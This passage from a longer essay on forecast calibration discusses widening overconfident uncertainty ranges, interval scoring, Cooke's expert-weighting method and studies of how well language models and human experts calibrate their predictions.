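Two studies from 2026 show how much information can survive poor calibration, and how to recognise ranges that need little correction. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open problems in geometry that it had at least an even chance of solving, with a probability for each. After the team removed problems that were already solved or badly stated, 87 remained. The model's average probability was 62%, but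 it solved only nine, or 10%. It would have scored better by answering 50% every time.

Its ranking was still useful. It solved four of the 17 problems to which it gave at least 75% and five of the other 70, so its success rate was 3.3 times as high in the first group. Dividing all its odds by 16 would reduce the expected number of solutions to nine without changing the order. A stated 82.5% would become 23%, and 52.5% would become 6%. Pulling the probabilities towards 50% could not have reduced the expected number to nine, since none of them was below 50%.

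The evidence for the ranking is weak because there were only nine successes. A randomly chosen solved problem had a higher probability than a randomly chosen unsolved one 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The sampling error on the 71% is about 10 percentage points. Some of the solutions also came from the same argument, so the effective sample is even smaller.

In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) had six language models predict the results of economic studies from the studies' published plans. The sample had up to 1,459 questions from 36 papers, all released after the models' training data ended. The 80% ranges contained 75% to 83% of the results for five models and 65% for the oldest, GPT-5.1. Wider ranges generally went with larger errors, so readers could use the widths to judge which predictions to trust less.

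If errors were normally distributed, GPT-5.1's ranges would need to be widened by a factor of about 1.36. If a newer model's 80% ranges were already right, widening them by the same factor would make them contain about 92% of results. Using one forecaster's record can therefore make a better forecaster's ranges too wide, even when both answer the same questions.

### Why people prefer narrow ranges

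Yaniv and Foster (1995), in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, argue that people weigh an estimate's accuracy against how informative it is. In one of their experiments, people compared two estimates of the number of countries in the United Nations in 1987, "140 to 150" and "50 to 300", and were told that the right answer was 159. Ninety per cent preferred the narrow range, although only the wide one contained the answer.

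That preference has some justification, because a near miss from a narrow range can be more useful than a hit from a very wide one. Which range is better depends on the claimed chance. If both had been 90% ranges, the narrow one would have an interval score of 10 + 20 · 9 = 190 and the wide one 250, so the narrow one would be better, since lower scores are better. As 95% ranges they would score 370 and 250, which favors the wide one.

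In *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation* (1997), Yaniv and Foster asked 43 people for 95% ranges on 42 general-knowledge questions. The ranges contained the right answer 43% of the time. These results match the 5-to-17-fold widening that Mandelkern and his co-author describe. The lowest factor anyone needed for their ranges to contain the right answer 95% of the time was 5, and the median was 17. For someone who put the US population between 200 and 260 million, a factor of 5 gives 80 to 380 million. A factor of 17 gives −280 to 740 million, a range that contains very little information.

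The same study gives a good reason to use a uniform factor. For the typical participant, the width of a range and the size of the error had a correlation of 0.76 on a logarithmic scale. People knew which answers were shaky and gave wider ranges for them, but not wide enough. Multiplying every range by the same factor keeps this information because it preserves the ranges' relative widths.

Most of the extreme widening also comes from asking for 95% coverage. In another part of the study, people answered as if a friend had asked, choosing a scale as coarse or fine as they liked. Making the ranges 3 times as wide would have covered 80% of the answers, and making them 5 times as wide would have covered 88%. The median person needed ranges 9 times as wide to reach 95%. An analyst working with people like these would do better to publish an 80% range than to widen every range to cover a few very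 large errors.

Yaniv and Foster also note that experts are rewarded for a narrow range as soon as the client hears it, but are penalized for a miss only later, if at all. An inflation factor can correct the ranges that this incentive produces, though it does not remove the incentive.

### Ranges that are right only on average

Computational chemists often use models that cannot fit the data exactly with any parameter values. Some therefore increase the uncertainty of the parameters until the predicted errors are as large, on average, as the real ones. In *The parameters uncertainty inflation fallacy*, Pernot (2016) shows that the resulting ranges can still be wrong nearly everywhere.

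Calculated vibration frequencies of molecules are usually too high, so chemists multiply them by a factor of about 0.947. Giving this factor an uncertainty of 0.020 makes the width of the range proportional to the frequency, so two standard deviations are 20 units at a frequency of 500 and 120 units at 3,000. The real errors are about equally large at all frequencies, so the ranges were too narrow for low frequencies and too wide for high ones. For 2,279 frequencies, ranges meant to contain 95% of the measured values contained 82%.

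Good overall coverage would not have ruled out the problem. In a test on the heat released when solids form, 95% ranges contained 93% of the values overall. But for the solids with the lowest values, the ranges contained every value and were about 65% too wide, while all the misses were among the other solids. For the viscosity of argon, Pernot also found that several ways of spreading the extra uncertainty over two parameters fitted the data about equally well but gave ranges of very different shapes.

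Shlyakhter's factor multiplies the final range without changing the model's parameters, so it avoids that last difficulty but not the others. If the stated widths vary in the wrong way from case to case, multiplying them all by the same number cannot correct the pattern. In the frequency example, adding a constant error to every prediction worked much better than adding a proportional one.

An analyst can look for this fault by checking coverage separately for groups that were identifiable in advance, such as small and large projects, or short and long forecasts. This check requires more past cases than estimating a single widening factor. With 20 cases in a group, observed coverage will often fall anywhere from 80 to 100% when true coverage is 90%.

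### When somebody else has widened the range already

A factor estimated from raw ranges is too large for ranges that somebody has already widened. For example, the published uncertainty in Newton's gravitational constant includes a factor of 3.9. A user who doubles that uncertainty to correct for physicists' usual overconfidence makes the range nearly eight times as wide as the measurements implied.

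In two example cases, widening a range twice by the correct factor gives a higher, and therefore worse, expected interval score than not widening it. If u is 1 and two analysts each apply the correct factor of 1.8, the expected score is 11.3, compared with 8.6 for widening once and 10.6 for not widening at all. If u is 3 and the correct factor is 3.8, the expected score is 47 for widening twice and 32.7 for not widening.

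Experts may also narrow their ranges because they expect someone to widen them, as Savage warned. Suppose an expert believes that a cost lies within 15 million of the estimate, when the range should be 30 million either way. The client has learned to double the expert's ranges. The expert finds out and reports 7.5 million, so the client ends up with the 15 million the expert believes in. The client sees more misses and raises the factor to 4, and the expert responds by reporting 3.75 million. The reported range becomes meaningless and the factor keeps growing, while the range the client uses stays at 15 million.

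Yaniv and Foster observe that the size of an error depends on what the expert knows, whereas the ratio of error to width also depends on the expert's strategy in setting the range. Normalised errors are such ratios, so a widening factor calculated when nobody adjusted the ranges may fail once experts know that their ranges will be adjusted.

Scoring the range an expert reports, before any widening, discourages the expert from narrowing it to offset the widening. If the expert's errors are normally distributed, halving the honest range worsens the expected interval score from 4.1 to 6.3. Scoring is a deterrent only when outcomes are known soon enough to affect the expert's reputation or pay. It can't deter people forecasting extinction by 2100, so the best protection in their case is to ask for the range before telling them the widening factor.

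### Giving more weight to better experts

Roger Cooke, a mathematician who works on risk, developed the Classical Model, a method that picks out reliable experts instead of widening everyone's ranges. Besides the questions of interest, each expert answers about ten or more "seed" questions from the same field, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. For each question, the expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile.

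These percentiles divide the possible answers into four bins, which should receive 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, gives the test statistic as

T = 2N · Σ sₖ ln(sₖ/pₖ)

where N is the number of seed questions, pₖ the share that bin k should receive and sₖ the share it did receive. The calibration score is the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a T at least this large. With 20 questions, the ideal counts are 1, 9, 9 and 1. An expert with counts of 2, 8, 8 and 2 has a T of 1.8 and a calibration score of 0.62. For counts of 4, 6, 6 and 4, T is 12.5 and the score only 0.006.

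An information score then measures how concentrated the expert's distributions are compared with a flat one over the range of plausible answers. Each expert's weight is the calibration score times the information score, or zero if the calibration score falls below a cut-off. Making every range half as wide adds at most about 0.6 to the information score, which cannot make up for a calibration score a hundred times lower. The analyst averages the experts' distributions using these weights, so the combined range is wider where good experts disagree.

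Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, collected 49 studies with 516 experts. Only 133 had calibration scores above 5%, but most studies had at least one who did. Cooke and colleagues tested performance weighting by setting the weights on about 80% of the seed questions and scoring the combined forecast on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies. The performance-weighted forecasts had a slightly lower average calibration score, 0.43 against 0.54, but they were more informative, and the product of calibration and informativeness was higher.

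They also tested whether the differences between experts were due to luck. For each study, they shuffled the answers among the experts 1,000 times to create artificial panels. If the differences were random, the real panel's average calibration score should exceed 95% of the shuffled ones in two or three studies. It did so in 20. Some experts are consistently better than others, and a uniform factor does not account for this.

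The weights can be unstable. In a study of ice sheets with 20 experts, eight received some weight in at least one division of the seed questions. For seven of those eight, the weight ranged from none of the total to all of it, depending on which questions the analyst used. Critics have also pointed out that the calibration score, unlike the interval score, does not always reward an honest answer.

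Calleo adds that the calibration test assumes the seed questions are independent. If ten questions are about prices in different countries and oil suddenly becomes expensive, an expert with perfectly calibrated ranges may miss most of them at once. In simulations with dependent questions, the usual test rejected up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts, when it should have rejected 5%. In three real studies, 18 to 21 seed questions carried about as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. Some of the 383 experts with low scores in Cooke's collection may therefore have scored low because of a single piece of bad luck rather than overconfidence.

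Cooke's method also works with groups of language models. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) finds that the method gives the best overall balance of accuracy, calibration and robustness, though it is not the best on every measure. Its advantage was clearest when some of the models were unreliable.

The method can choose among experts, but it cannot correct a panel whose members are all overconfident in the same way. It also needs seed questions that resemble the real one. For the chance of an AI catastrophe, the closest are questions about AI progress, but accuracy on such short-run questions has shown almost no connection with views on the long-run risk.

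### Different factors for different studies

A simpler selective approach sorts studies into groups by quality and gives each group its own factor. Suppose half of a set of studies state their standard deviations correctly, with normal errors, and the other half follow Shlyakhter's curve with u = 3. A single factor of 2.6 brings overall coverage to 90%, but it covers practically all outcomes in the first half and only 80% in the second.

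| Rule | Score, careful studies | Score, careless studies | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No widening | 4.1 | 32.7 | 18.4 |
| One factor of 2.6 | 8.7 | 19.5 | 14.1 |
| No widening for careful studies, 3.8 for careless ones | 4.1 | 17.8 | 11.0 |

The single factor removes more than half of the avoidable loss, and separate factors remove the rest. In this example, separate factors still beat the single one if the analyst puts up to about a quarter of the studies in the wrong group.

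The analyst has to sort studies by features that were visible before the outcome, such as whether an independent team repeated the work or whether the authors had to predict known cases first. Reputation is a poor guide, as Bailey's national laboratories showed. Groups with a short record will have unstable factors, so an analyst with only a handful of cases should stay close to the factor for all studies together.

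### What to publish

A reader who sees only a widened range cannot tell how much of the width came from the expert and how much from the correction. A complete report for the construction firm's next project might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Estimate | 100 million |
| Stated 90% range | 84 to 116 million |
| Earlier adjustments | none |
| Inflation factor, for a 90% range | 1.86 |
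| Record | the firm's last five projects, none left out |
| Widened 90% range | 69 to 131 million |
| With the factor for energy projections (3.8) | 37 to 163 million |

The entry for earlier adjustments helps prevent widening the same range twice. The record lets a reader object that five projects are too few, or that the next project is a tunnel and the earlier ones were offices. The last row shows how much the answer depends on which record is used.

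For a probability, the report should also say whether the original figure was a median or a mean, and which of the two the analyst held fixed when widening the range. If a decision depends on a limit, the report should give the chance of exceeding that limit before and after widening. A regulator can use those figures even if the widened range runs from almost zero to nearly one half.
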